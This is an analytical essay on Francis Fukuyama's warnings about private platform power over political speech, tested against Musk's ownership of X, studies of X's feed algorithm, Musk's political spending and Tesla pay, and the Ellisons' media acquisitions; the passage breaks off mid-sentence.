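# Francis Fukuyama on Elon Musk, Twitter/X and private control over public speech

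## Fukuyama's warning about platform power before Musk

Francis Fukuyama is an American political scientist at Stanford University. His most famous book, *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), argued that liberal democracy is the final form of government. Since at least 2018 he has also written about internet platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, where users publish content and the company decides who sees it. He argues that a few of these companies have more power over political speech than any private owner should have. He first made this argument before Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, and he later treated the purchase as an example of the danger he had warned about.

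Fukuyama developed the warning most fully in the Working Group on Platform Scale, which he led. Stanford's Program on Democracy and the Internet convened the group in January 2020 to study the power of Google, Facebook, Amazon, Twitter and Apple and to recommend remedies if it found harm, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*. CIPE's *Francis Fukuyama on the Future of Technology and Democracy* lists the other members as Barak Richman, Ashish Goel, Roberta Katz, Doug Melamed and Marietje Schaake. The group reported in November 2020, the month of the US presidential election.

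### The loaded weapon

A platform's owner has editorial power, the ability to decide which lawful speech to amplify, demote, label or remove. The owner exercises it through content moderation, in which the platform removes, labels or demotes posts under its own rules, and through a recommendation algorithm, the software that selects and orders the posts each user sees. Newspapers, magazines and broadcasters (the "legacy media") have always had this power over their own output, and Fukuyama does not object to it there. He told ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, in December 2020 that the platforms' control of political speech "wouldn't be a problem if they weren't so large". He objects to editorial power at platform scale, the size at which a company's choices about content can sway large numbers of citizens.

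In their chapter *Comparative Media Regulation in the United States and Europe*, Fukuyama and Grotto argue that a platform's size matters so much because it leaves others few alternatives. A reader who dislikes the New York Times can buy a different paper, and a writer whom the Times turns down can try a different editor, but someone whose video YouTube takes down has few other ways to reach so wide an audience. They liken Facebook and Google, with Twitter some way behind, to the three American television networks of the 1950s. No network had a monopoly, but together they had enormous influence over what millions of people saw and heard.

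Fukuyama infers the platforms' political power from their reach. The inference is plausible, but neither the chapter nor the ProMarket interview gives a figure for how many votes a change to a feed can move, and the size of the danger depends on that number.

The working group's report compared the platforms' growing political power to "a loaded weapon sitting on the table in front of us". Fukuyama, Richman and Goel developed the comparison in *How to Save Democracy From Technology* (2021), in Foreign Affairs. According to Democracy Digest's summary, published under the same title, the people now sitting across the table probably won't pick up the gun, but someone with worse intentions could come along and do so. The argument for reducing the platforms' power therefore doesn't require accusing Jack Dorsey, who then ran Twitter, or Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook, of bad intentions.

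In *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy* (2021), a Journal of Democracy essay also published in Portuguese as *Tornando a internet segura para a democracia* (2021), Fukuyama invokes the old principle that no democracy should depend on the good intentions of the powerful. He cites the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people should choose the rules of a fair society without knowing whom those rules will favour, and James Madison, who wanted to control power by dividing it. Madison was concerned with the state, but Fukuyama extends the point to private power, since nobody can vote a platform's owner out of office. He reasons that only government regulation or competition from other private powers can check such an owner, and that Americans have usually preferred competition. It follows that the power itself must be reduced, whoever holds it.

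When ProMarket asked which companies he had in mind, Fukuyama named Facebook, Google and Twitter, and added that Twitter had a smaller reach but "in a way, it's much more political". He didn't explain why, but the Journal of Democracy essay gives part of the reason when it describes Twitter as Trump's main channel to his followers. The remark is somewhat at odds with a theory based on scale. If Twitter can be more political than Facebook with far fewer users, then a platform's political influence depends on who uses it as well as how many people do, and a buyer could gain a good deal of influence without buying the largest audience. Fukuyama saw the danger of a sale, and told ProMarket that people might approve of what Dorsey was doing at the time, but a conservative media empire might buy Twitter tomorrow and start flagging things in the opposite direction.

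### Lawful speech, private owners and the state

The First Amendment bars the US government, but not private companies, from abridging freedom of speech. It also protects a platform's right to carry or refuse what it likes, just as it protects a newspaper's, so conservatives who accuse Facebook of "censorship" have no legal case. Fukuyama and Grotto accept this, but say the platforms have a problem of "basic legitimacy, brought on by their scale". Facebook exercises something like a government's power, but it is a for-profit company that one man largely controls, and they think an internal "Supreme Court" for moderation appeals does nothing to make it democratic. They also cite an odd consequence of the law, pointed out by the Stanford lawyer Daphne Keller: if a platform restricts speech to please a foreign authoritarian government, the First Amendment shields that decision from American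 regulators.

Fukuyama thinks it would be no better to let the state decide. His critics in the Journal of Democracy complained that his proposals would leave hate speech and conspiracy theories in circulation. He replied, in Fukuyama (2021), *The Future of Platform Power*, that they had overlooked "the illegitimacy of using either public or private power to suppress this hazard". American law protects speech that is untrue, scurrilous or hostile to democracy, unless it incites violence or other crimes. Tens of millions of Americans believed that Trump had won the 2020 election. Fukuyama calls this belief false and deeply harmful, but says that the people who hold it should be persuaded rather than silenced.

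Fukuyama wants public policy to target artificial amplification and the deliberate silencing of particular voices. On Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn't* in 2020, the economist Luigi Zingales drew a comparison with a telephone company, which does not filter a caller's conspiracy theory but does not promote it either. Fukuyama agreed, and said that the target should be whatever "the platforms have cooked up" beyond the posts of a user's own friends. This distinction is hard to apply in practice. Any feed that does not simply list posts by date has to rank them, and every ranking lifts some posts above others, so a rule against all amplification would forbid nearly everything a recommendation algorithm does. Fukuyama's answer is to change who does the ranking by letting users choose middleware, independent software that sits between them and the platform and filters, ranks or labels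 content.

### The remedies he rejected

He arrived at middleware largely by elimination. In the Journal of Democracy essay, he says he is not sure it will work but defends it because the four alternatives look worse.

The obvious remedy is to use antitrust law to break up Facebook and Google. Fukuyama grants that splitting them into a dozen companies "would solve our problem", but he does not expect it to happen. Since the 1980s American courts have judged antitrust cases mainly by harm to consumers, usually measured in prices, and these services charge their users nothing. The old cases against IBM and Microsoft took years. Even a victory might not last, because a network becomes more useful as more people join it, and one of the "baby Facebooks" could soon grow to the size of its parent. The remedies a court might more realistically order, such as limits on buying start-ups, would barely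 reduce a platform's power over political discussion.

Fukuyama also came to object to using antitrust for political goals, changing his mind within a year. In a January 2020 column in the Mail & Guardian, *Web threatens democracy and must be regulated*, he wrote that the political harms of scale "ought to be considered in antitrust enforcement". By December he was telling ProMarket that pursuing political goals through antitrust "could be fairly dangerous". His example was the Trump administration's attempt to block AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, the owner of CNN, which he attributed to dislike of CNN's coverage. He was applying to the government the test he had applied to Dorsey, since an enforcer with political discretion is another powerful person whose good intentions everybody has to assume.

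Content regulation has an American precedent in the Fairness Doctrine, under which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required broadcasters to give balanced coverage of public controversies. The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), partly because broadcast frequencies were scarce. Conservatives thought the FCC used the rule against them, and the commission dropped it in 1987. Fukuyama doubts that anyone could revive it in such a polarised country. He asks whether the media would have to give balanced coverage to the claim that the 2020 election was stolen. Germany has more social consensus and more trust in government, which is why it can fine platforms that leave illegal content up. Fukuyama and Grotto add that a duty of balance might lead platforms to avoid controversial material altogether, which was a common complaint about the original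 doctrine.

Data portability would let users take their data to a rival service, much as they can keep a telephone number when they switch carriers. But the data that matter most to a platform are records of how people behave on it, and it is unclear who owns them. These records also differ so much between platforms that a rival could make little use of them. A user's network of friends is even harder to move, because the friends would have to consent.

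Privacy law, the last of the four, would stop a company from using data gathered in one business to gain an advantage in another. Fukuyama favours such protection for its own sake but calls the problem it solves "a bit orthogonal" to the one that concerns him. Facebook and Google already hold enormous amounts of data, and limits on future collection might hurt new competitors more than those two companies.

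Most of these objections are predictions about American courts and politics, and several could prove wrong under a different Congress. The objection from network effects is stronger because it would hold even if a judge were sympathetic.

### Alex Jones and Donald Trump

In August 2018 Facebook, Apple, Spotify and YouTube removed material by Alex Jones, the conspiracy theorist behind the Infowars channel. In *Social Media and Censorship* (2018), published in The American Interest, Fukuyama called Jones "completely toxic" and was "not unhappy" to see him lose visibility. But he was "very uncomfortable" that Facebook, a private company with a near-monopoly, had made the choice. He thought Jones's followers should have somewhere else to go.

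Twitter suspended Trump's account after his supporters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and Facebook and other companies took similar steps. Fukuyama thought the suspension could be defended as a short-term response to the danger of violence, but he noted that it had effectively silenced Trump in the following days and said conservative critics were raising a fair question about the companies' power. In July he wrote that he had been "happy" about the ban but that the power behind it "should be troubling to any supporter of liberal democracy". He pointed out that Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, and the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been troubled too.

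Fukuyama's judgement of the platforms' power did not change between the two cases, even though the companies had now removed a sitting president, but his remedies did. In 2018 he wanted the platforms to admit that they were media companies and to curate more responsibly. He also wanted them smaller, and suggested legislation to reverse Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and Google's purchase of YouTube. By 2021 he wanted to take political curation away from them and no longer saw antitrust as the way to do it. He also corrected his reading of Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. In 2018 he said the shield applied only if a platform did not act like a media company. In their later chapter, he and Grotto call that kind of reading a frequent mistake, since Congress meant the law to let platforms moderate without fear of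 lawsuits.

### The charge that he wants censorship

A video clip that spread widely online has given Fukuyama a reputation for wanting the opposite of all this. *A Free and Open Internet Is a Threat to the Establishment*, published in Mises Wire by a libertarian institute, quotes the clip at some length. In it he calls freedom of speech and the marketplace of ideas "18th century notions" that recent decades have shown to be false. He asks how one could regulate noxious content consistently with the First Amendment. He imagines American law moving closer to Germany's, where the government can designate something as hate speech and prevent its spread, and asks how that could be achieved politically. The article treats his remarks as an admission that the Washington establishment supported free speech only while it controlled the flow of information. It gives neither the date nor the occasion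 of the remarks, so it is hard to tell whether he was recommending the German model or thinking through what it would take.

Fukuyama had made part of the clip's argument before. He said on the podcast in 2020 that a "free-for-all market of ideas" no longer works on giant platforms, and he wrote in July 2021 that the marketplace of ideas "has indeed failed". In the 2021 article he blamed the failure largely on the platforms' power to distort that marketplace, and he proposed breaking their hold on the market rather than restricting speakers. But the clip's German passage is hard to reconcile with that article, in which he deplored toxic speech but was "not willing to try solving the problem by discarding the right to free expression".

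The clip exposes an ambiguity that was already present in Fukuyama's views. Some of his objections to state control of content are about principle, and others are only about feasibility. In the January 2020 column, he called content regulation a dead end "not in principle but as a matter of practice". Anyone who had read that sentence would be less surprised by the clip.

But the charge does not accurately describe what he has proposed. He told ProMarket that under his scheme followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory would probably get a QAnon filter, and that the aim should not be to stamp out every objectionable theory. In *Why Middleware Is the Only Solution to Platform Power* (2023), he still argued that neither the platforms nor the state could be relied on to regulate content.

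Fukuyama's academic critics attacked him from the other side. In their contribution to *The Future of Platform Power*, Robert Faris and Joan Donovan objected to his "narrow definition of the problem", and he quotes them as saying that he effectively dismissed the threat from people who use open forums to manipulate debate and harass minorities. He answered that he considered this the central threat to American democracy, but that platforms were the wrong institutions to guard against it. He wrote that people who wanted platforms to take on this role should consider how they would feel if a media tycoon like Rupert Murdoch owned Twitter.

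## Musk's purchase of Twitter and the comparison with Berlusconi

In April 2022 Elon Musk offered to buy Twitter for $54.20 a share. Kornbluh (2022), in *Obama's Right, Elon's Wrong*, quotes his letter to Twitter's chairman, in which he called free speech "a societal imperative for a functioning democracy". The board accepted the offer, worth about $44 billion. In July Musk tried to withdraw, saying that Twitter had understated its number of fake accounts, and Twitter sued in Delaware to hold him to the contract. Shortly before the trial he agreed to go ahead with the purchase, and he took control on 27 October 2022.

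Musk soon loosened the rules on who could post. Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, notes that he dismissed about half the staff, restored Trump's suspended account after polling users, and welcomed far-right figures back. The main "For You" feed also began to show more posts from accounts that users do not follow. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, report that the share of these posts rose from 37 percent in 2023 to about half in 2024. The recommendation algorithm therefore determines more of what people read on X than it did before.

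Musk has since moved X between his companies while keeping control of it. His artificial intelligence company, xAI, took over X in 2025, and SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Musk's wants to merge SpaceX and Tesla* (2026). SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, but Musk still holds 84 percent of the votes, according to *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap* (Parekh, 2026). In late November, directors of SpaceX and Tesla were negotiating a merger that could leave him with about 74 percent of the votes in the combined company.

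### The Berlusconi pattern

In March 2023, four months after the purchase, Fukuyama argued for middleware in general terms. He discussed the purchase itself in January 2025, shortly before Trump's second inauguration, in *Elon Musk and the Decline of Western Civilization*, a column for the online magazine Persuasion. The title adapts that of a 2021 blog post that named Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister, as the chief villain of the West's decline. The column calls Musk an American oligarch "in the Berlusconi mold".

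Fukuyama uses "oligarch" to mean a rich person who buys media to gain political influence and uses that influence to protect a business. He says Berlusconi invented the method in the 1990s, and he blames its success for Italy's failure to reform its institutions after the old party system collapsed. Businessmen in post-communist countries then copied it. He names Igor Kolomoisky and Rinat Akhmetov in Ukraine and Andrej Babiš in the Czech Republic, who bought declining newspapers and broadcasters with money from their other businesses, then used them to help protect those businesses. In his account, the harm to democracy is undue influence and corruption.

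Berlusconi is an imperfect example of the pattern. The Washington Examiner's *The death of Silvio Berlusconi signals a passing of the torch* recounts that his seed money came from construction but that he made his fortune in the media. He went into television in the 1970s and into politics only in 1994. Television was his main business long before it helped him win office, and it was a large part of what he had to protect once he was there. Babiš fits the pattern better. He was already rich from food and chemicals when he bought two leading Czech newspapers in 2013, and he became prime minister four years later. Musk also made his money elsewhere and bought his media property late, so he resembles Babiš more than he resembles Berlusconi, with whom Fukuyama compares him.

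### What Musk was buying

Fukuyama says that Musk bought Twitter to gain political influence, "which he did in spades", and not for economic reasons or to defend free speech. Musk himself claimed to be acting for the good of society and not for profit, the journalist Molly Ball wrote in *Why Elon Musk Really Bought Twitter*. The dispute is about the free-speech motive, which others doubted well before Fukuyama's column. In Project Syndicate's *Elon Musk's Not-so-Hidden Agenda*, the philosopher Jason Stanley called Musk's official explanation for the purchase "so unconvincing that the question won't go away".

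Musk's attempt to withdraw from the purchase counts somewhat against Fukuyama, who does not discuss it. Someone set on buying political influence would not normally fight a lawsuit to avoid getting it. However, technology shares had fallen since April, and Musk may still have wanted the company for less money. He completed the deal under threat of a court order, so we can infer little about how much he valued the influence from his paying $44 billion for a business worth much less.

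The timing also raises a doubt about Fukuyama's account of Musk's motive, since Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, more than twenty months after taking over Twitter. Fukuyama infers the motive from what Musk eventually did with the platform, but people often buy a thing for one reason and use it for another. His larger argument doesn't depend on the motive, because the platform's power, which he compares to a loaded weapon on a table, is dangerous whatever Musk intended when he bought it.

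### Whether X became a "MAGA megaphone"

Fukuyama writes that X went from "slightly left-of-center" to a megaphone for Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement, and that Musk broadcasts his opinions on it many times a day. Musk plainly does post that often. Whether the algorithm favours the right, and whether Musk made it do so, are harder to establish.

Twitter's ranking algorithm already leaned right before Musk bought the company. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports an experiment in which a randomly chosen control group of nearly two million daily active accounts kept a feed in reverse chronological order. Compared with that feed, the algorithmic feed boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. Fukuyama may be right that Twitter's staff or its most active users leaned left, but a rightward tilt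 in today's feed isn't by itself evidence that Musk put it there.

The best evidence on the 2024 election period comes from Ye and colleagues, who created 120 artificial accounts and collected 9.79 million posts from their feeds between 2 October and 19 November 2024. Thirty accounts followed nobody, so their feeds show what X offers a newcomer. The rest followed left-leaning, right-leaning or balanced sets of politicians and news outlets. Among the twenty users X recommended most to the thirty accounts that followed nobody, right-leaning users made up 30 percent of the exposure and left-leaning users 13 percent. Among the top hundred, the figures were 31 and 21 percent.

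Among the other accounts, balanced ones received a roughly even mix, and partisan ones mostly received posts from their own side. Left-leaning accounts saw some users, including Musk, much less often than balanced accounts did, so his posts largely missed the people least likely to agree with him. The artificial accounts never clicked on or replied to anything, so the audit also can't establish what X shows a real person who keeps stopping to read posts that make him angry.

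Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic examined whether Musk's own reach changed during 2024. Using a statistical test, they found a sudden jump at about 13 July, and they then compared Musk's gains with those of other prominent accounts. Iyer reports that Musk's posts gained about 6.4 million views beyond the rise for other accounts, an increase of 138 percent. A gunman tried to kill Trump that day, and Musk endorsed Trump hours later. The comparison with other accounts removes the effect of a general surge of interest in politics, but not the extra interest that people would naturally take in the world's richest man when he made an endorsement at such a moment.

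Their results for the parties were weaker. Republican accounts had more views than Democratic ones even before July and gained about 952,000 more afterwards, but reposts showed no significant partisan difference. In 2026, Graham described the playing field as tilted towards right-leaning accounts from that July onwards, a stronger claim than those mixed results support. Joe Bak-Coleman, an outside researcher whom Iyer consulted, thought it hard to tell whether the pattern was intentional or "a quirk of a warped algorithm".

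### Whether X changes opinions

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) went beyond auditing what people see and measured how it affects them. In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, they randomly assigned active American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey.

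Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved to the right on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. On an index combining all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, about an eighth of the typical spread of opinion among respondents.

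They also recorded what each feed contained. Conservative posts were about 20 percent more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3 percent more common. Posts from news organisations were 58 percent less common, while posts from political activists were 27 percent more common. The drop in news posts was much larger than the gap between the conservative and liberal increases. This is relevant to Fukuyama's complaint about editorial power, because a platform that shows users fewer posts from news organisations weakens the institutions that might check its owner.

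Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on users' opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, and they keep following them after it is switched off. If so, earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which switched the algorithm off and found no political effect, may have missed the influence it had already had on users. However, the two groups of users had chosen different feeds before the experiment, and they may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

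The result supports only cautious conclusions, since the main effects rest on about 1,200 people and the margins of error are wide. The true figure for policy priorities could be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points. The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, as Democrats hardly changed. Participants did not become more likely to identify with a party or more hostile to the other one.

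Hostility between the parties changes when researchers control how posts are ranked. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment in which a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hatred or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in volunteers' X feeds. According to Graham, reducing such posts shifted feelings about political opponents by more than two points on a hundred-point scale, a change that would normally take about three years. An owner who wanted to change the level of partisan hostility could evidently do so. The experiment indicates how large that power is, but not how Musk has used it.

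The Gauthier experiment also took place a year before Musk endorsed Trump. It is good evidence that X's feed moved some opinions to the right in 2023, but it can't show what the feed did in autumn 2024.

### Whether X elected Trump

Fukuyama claims that X and the roughly $250 million that Musk donated "did a lot to help Trump get elected". *How Elon Musk Learned to Love Political Spending Again* (de Guzman, 2026) supports the figure, putting Musk's spending on Trump's campaign at more than $250 million. *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk's political influence* (Cameron, 2026) gives a total of over $291 million for Trump and other Republican candidates. Part of the money paid for a large operation to knock on doors and get supporters to the polls.

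The claim about its effect is much harder to test. None of these studies of X measured votes, and party identification, the outcome closest to a vote in the Gauthier experiment, did not change. But Trump would have lost if about 230,000 more people in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin had voted for Kamala Harris, and a survey of 5,000 people can't detect an effect that small. Fukuyama also doesn't separate the platform's effect from that of the money, so even proof that Musk's help was decisive wouldn't show how much of it came from owning X.

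The midterm elections of November 2026 are a useful test of Musk's political influence. Musk still owned X, posted steadily for Republicans and gave them more than $445 million, the most any donor had given in a single election cycle. Democrats won both houses of Congress, as well as the governorship and a Senate seat in Texas, where Musk had concentrated his spending. Cameron quotes the law professor Ciara Torres-Spelliscy, who says such spending can backfire when voters think a billionaire is trying to buy an election. James Talarico, who won the Texas Senate seat, made that accusation in his campaign.

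One defeat doesn't show that X has no influence, because nobody knows how badly Republicans would have done without Musk. In Fortune's *'A massive rebuke of the last two years of the Trump administration'* (2026), the elections scholar Charlie Hunt describes a shift towards Democrats in virtually every kind of place, which no single donor or platform could easily have stopped. But the result does rule out the idea that Musk can decide elections when he likes. It is still consistent with Fukuyama's more modest statement that platforms "can influence the outcome of elections", which the 2023 experiment makes plausible for a very close election.

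### What office did for his companies

Trump made Musk co-head of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was set up to shrink the federal government. Fukuyama thought there was "no need to document" the conflicts of interest, given how much the government matters to Tesla and SpaceX. He is right that the conflicts existed. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk's $445 million political gamble backfires as Democrats win big* (2026) puts the federal business of Musk's companies in the billions of dollars, and Musk had a role in deciding what the government should cut.

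Under the Berlusconi pattern, though, influence is supposed to protect the business, and Musk's record on this is mixed. Mesa (2026) recounts in *How the blue wave could hand Elon Musk major wins* that Trump's main budget bill abolished the $7,500 tax credit for electric cars in 2025 despite Musk's furious public opposition. Tesla's deliveries fell 9 percent that year. The White House also asked for a 23 percent cut to NASA, a major SpaceX customer, although it wanted more money for the moon programme that uses SpaceX's Starship rocket. The clearest benefit to Musk was protection from scrutiny, as Republicans in Congress blocked Democratic attempts to subpoena him.

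Mesa argues that several Democratic priorities, including credits for electric cars and clean energy, would suit Musk's companies better than what Republicans delivered. If that is right, Musk spent nearly half a billion dollars in 2026 on the party less useful to Tesla, which looks more like conviction than like Berlusconi's defence of his television stations. But Musk wrote in 2024 that ending subsidies would help Tesla, so he may have misjudged his interests rather than ignored them. Democrats plan to investigate DOGE after they take over Congress in January 2027, and have raised questions about SpaceX's contracts and its Starlink satellite service. Those inquiries may turn up documents that Fukuyama did not have.

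### One owner among many media

Fukuyama's last claim is that the FCC and a professional norm of neutrality restrained the old television networks, while no such constraints bind the platforms. That is fair for the years when the Fairness Doctrine was in force, but the contrast holds only within the United States. In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X for about forty days after Musk defied its orders to remove accounts, and Cameron reports that he eventually paid the fines and complied.

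In *Francis Fukuyama Gets It Wrong* (Splice Today, 2025), John Mac Ghlionn objects to the comparison with Italy. He was answering a later column about Musk and the Ellison family, but his argument applies equally to this one. He says that Berlusconi had most of the handful of channels Italians could watch, whereas Americans get their news from YouTube, TikTok, podcasts, newsletters and blogs, which no magnate could control entirely.

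Fukuyama is right that Musk has a far smaller share of the audience than Berlusconi had. Americans who dislike X can leave, and Iyer reports that more than 700,000 people joined a rival, Bluesky, in the weeks around the 2024 election. Fukuyama's general theory depends on people having few alternatives, and X fits that condition less well than YouTube or Facebook does.

Mac Ghlionn counts the people who produce news but overlooks the companies that distribute it. Podcasts and newsletters usually find their audiences through a company's feed, and YouTube and TikTok, which he cites as proof of variety, are themselves platforms with recommendation algorithms. Thousands of independent producers can therefore depend on a few companies to be heard. He also concedes that one post by Musk reaches more people in seconds than most professors reach in a lifetime. His objection shows that Musk does not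 monopolize information, but it is a weaker answer to the worry that Musk can make other people's posts more or less visible on a platform that politicians and journalists use heavily.

### The break with Trump

In the column, Fukuyama predicted trouble between Trump and Musk. He thought that "two large egos" would struggle to share attention, and he saw signs that Trump was already tiring of Musk. He didn't rule out a continuing role for Musk in politics even if Trump threw him out.

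Within five months, Musk fell out with Trump as Musk left the government in the late spring of 2025, and he called the budget bill a "disgusting abomination". Toohey (2025), in *How Musk went from tech hero*, quotes Fukuyama as saying at the time, "It is hard to imagine someone whose instincts for politics are worse". That judgment is in tension with Fukuyama's column, which had called Musk a more plausible successor to Trump than any of Trump's children, except that a president must be a citizen by birth. Musk also announced a new party in July 2025, but nothing came of it, whereas Berlusconi won a national election within months of founding his.

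Fukuyama did not foresee Musk's reconciliation with Trump. MPR News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Trump was presenting Musk with the National Medal of Science. Musk, meanwhile, was paying for the Republican campaign. After the defeat, Musk told an audience "I'm not MAGA" and said he felt foolish about the money. Trump replied that people who veer from MAGA "don't do very well", but granted that Musk had good intentions.

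Musk's place in government lasted only as long as Trump wanted him there, whereas Berlusconi and Babiš won office themselves and didn't need a patron. Musk's control of X never depended on Trump, and he kept it throughout their quarrel.

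## Musk, the Ellisons and the political power of great wealth

In September 2025, eight months after his column on the purchase of Twitter, Fukuyama wrote a sequel for Persuasion, *Our Coming Plutocracy*. A plutocracy is rule by the wealthy, or a political system in which wealth decides outcomes. Two pieces of news prompted the column. On 5 September, Tesla's board offered Musk shares worth up to a trillion dollars if the company met very ambitious targets. Meanwhile, Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison and his son David were assembling a group of media companies that might come to include CBS and CNN.

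Fukuyama thinks Musk's pay offer and the Ellisons' purchases are both bad for American democracy, "for somewhat different reasons". He objects to the "sheer size" of the pay offer and to the way of thinking about wealth that he sees behind it, though the offer gave Musk no new influence over what people read or watch. The Ellisons' purchases worry him because they would give one family direct influence over politics through the news, much as Twitter did for Musk. Both cases support his larger claim that two or three people now have enough money and media power to help swing a national election.

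### The trillion-dollar offer

To convey the size of the offer, Fukuyama divides $1 trillion by American GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year, which he puts at about $28 trillion. He concludes that Musk alone would have produced just over 3.5 percent of the country's output, and 340 million other people the rest. The division is correct but doesn't support that conclusion.

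GDP measures one year's production, whereas the trillion dollars was the most Musk's new shares could be worth if Tesla met a series of targets over several years. Spread over ten years, it would come to $100 billion a year, or about 0.36 percent of $28 trillion. Even that figure wouldn't measure Musk's contribution to output, because a rise in share price isn't part of GDP. It reflects what investors expect a company to earn in future, including from customers abroad. Fukuyama's comparison with the federal deficit has a similar problem. A trillion dollars would cover a little over half of that year's $1.9 trillion deficit, but only once, and Musk would first have to find buyers for the shares.

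It makes more sense to compare a fortune with other fortunes. In *Meet the New Bosses, Worse Than the Old Bosses*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) compares the five richest Americans of 1918, when Forbes published its first list of the country's top fortunes, with the fifteen richest of 2025. He uses a larger modern group because the population had more than tripled. The modern group is well ahead relative to both total national wealth and GDP. Economists often express wealth or debt as a ratio to GDP, which is fine as long as nobody reads the ratio as a share of what the country produced. Fukuyama was therefore right that wealth at the top is extreme by historical standards, although his own calculation doesn't show it.

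Fukuyama also rejects the idea that one person could create a trillion dollars of new wealth, which he associates with the novelist Ayn Rand and her heroic individualists. He grants that Musk is a genius at industrial organisation, but says Tesla also owes its success to its engineers, designers, marketers and factory workers, whom Musk almost never credits. He adds that many European and Japanese business leaders would find this individualism "anathema". In his view, Americans prospered because they trusted one another enough to build strong organisations.

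A Tesla director could accept all of this and still vote for the award. A board setting a chief executive's pay wants to know how much less the company would be worth without him, and even a small percentage of Tesla's value is an enormous sum. Fukuyama's better argument, in the same column, is that Musk shouldn't need such a reward to help his own company do well. *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* (Burleigh, 2026) valued his stake in Tesla at about $156.6 billion in October 2026, so a doubling of the share price would add about that much to his wealth without any award.

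### Money and control

Fukuyama thought the payout "not at all likely to happen". Musk's politics had damaged the brand, competition was growing, and Tesla was relying on robotaxis and humanoid robots that nobody had yet shown to be profitable. Shareholders approved the plan anyway in late 2025, but Fukuyama's forecast looks sound so far. A year after the vote, Kirkham (2026) reported in *Musk’s pay under a SpaceX-Tesla merger* that Musk had met none of the plan's targets. Tesla was worth about $1.6 trillion, and the first award requires a value of $2 trillion and an operational goal, such as putting a million robotaxis on the road. To collect everything, Musk would have to increase Tesla's market value nearly eightfold from its 2025 level.

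The proposed merger with SpaceX could slightly improve Musk's chances of a payout. The plan drops the operational goals if another company, even an affiliated one, takes over Tesla. The Irish Times' *Musk’s trillion-dollar pay deal has a convenient escape clause* (2026) presents this as an easier route to a huge payout. But the market value targets would still apply. The deal would have to value Tesla at $2 trillion before Musk received even the first award, nominally $20 billion in shares, and the six pay experts Kirkham consulted thought the price was unlikely to be high enough to trigger the larger awards.

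A merger would do much more for Musk's control of Tesla. In October 2025 he told investors he was concerned that he could build an "enormous robot army" and then "just be ousted at some point in the future". Even if he met every target in the pay plan, he would have only about 29 percent of Tesla's votes. But many of his SpaceX shares carry ten votes each, and Barclays analysts estimated that he would own about 37 percent of a merged company and have 56 percent of the votes. (Parekh's later figure was about 74 percent.) Charles Elson, a corporate governance specialist at the University of Delaware, told Kirkham that the pay package was "a distraction from the real story, which is complete control".

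Fukuyama noticed that Musk was threatening to walk away from Tesla and called it extortion, but he assumed that Musk wanted the money and largely overlooked the shareholder votes. Considering them would have strengthened his case, because he has warned since 2020 about private owners whom nobody can remove. X now belongs to SpaceX, so a merger with Tesla would put the platform and the carmaker in one company, with Musk holding a majority of the votes.

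Musk became the world's first trillionaire without the Tesla award. When SpaceX began trading in June 2026, Bloomberg's *Elon Musk becomes world’s first trillionaire after SpaceX IPO* (2026) put his fortune at almost $1.05 trillion. Burleigh reports that it was $1.32 trillion a few days later, fell to $683.6 billion by the start of August and recovered to $1.04 trillion in early October. By Burleigh's account, the October figure was about three and a half times the fortune of the next richest person, Google's co-founder Larry Page. It equals 3.7 percent of the GDP figure Fukuyama used. Fukuyama seems to have been right about the Tesla payout, but within nine months Musk had a fortune of the size that alarmed him, mostly from SpaceX, which the column doesn't discuss.

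### The Ellisons' media companies

When Fukuyama wrote, the Ellisons had acquired only part of the media empire he described. David Ellison's company Skydance had just bought Paramount, the owner of CBS and MTV, for $8 billion. Grantham-Philips (2026) reports in *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant* that the company then beat Netflix to Warner Bros. Discovery. That purchase closed on 6 October 2026 for $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion including debt. Fischer (2026) reports in *Paramount closes historic $110B deal for Warner Bros. Discovery to create Skydance* that the combined company, now called Skydance, has three film studios, two streaming services, a large group of cable channels and two national news networks, CBS and CNN. Larry Ellison guaranteed billions of dollars of the financing. Bari Weiss, whose publication the Free Press was also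 on Fukuyama's list, now runs CBS News.

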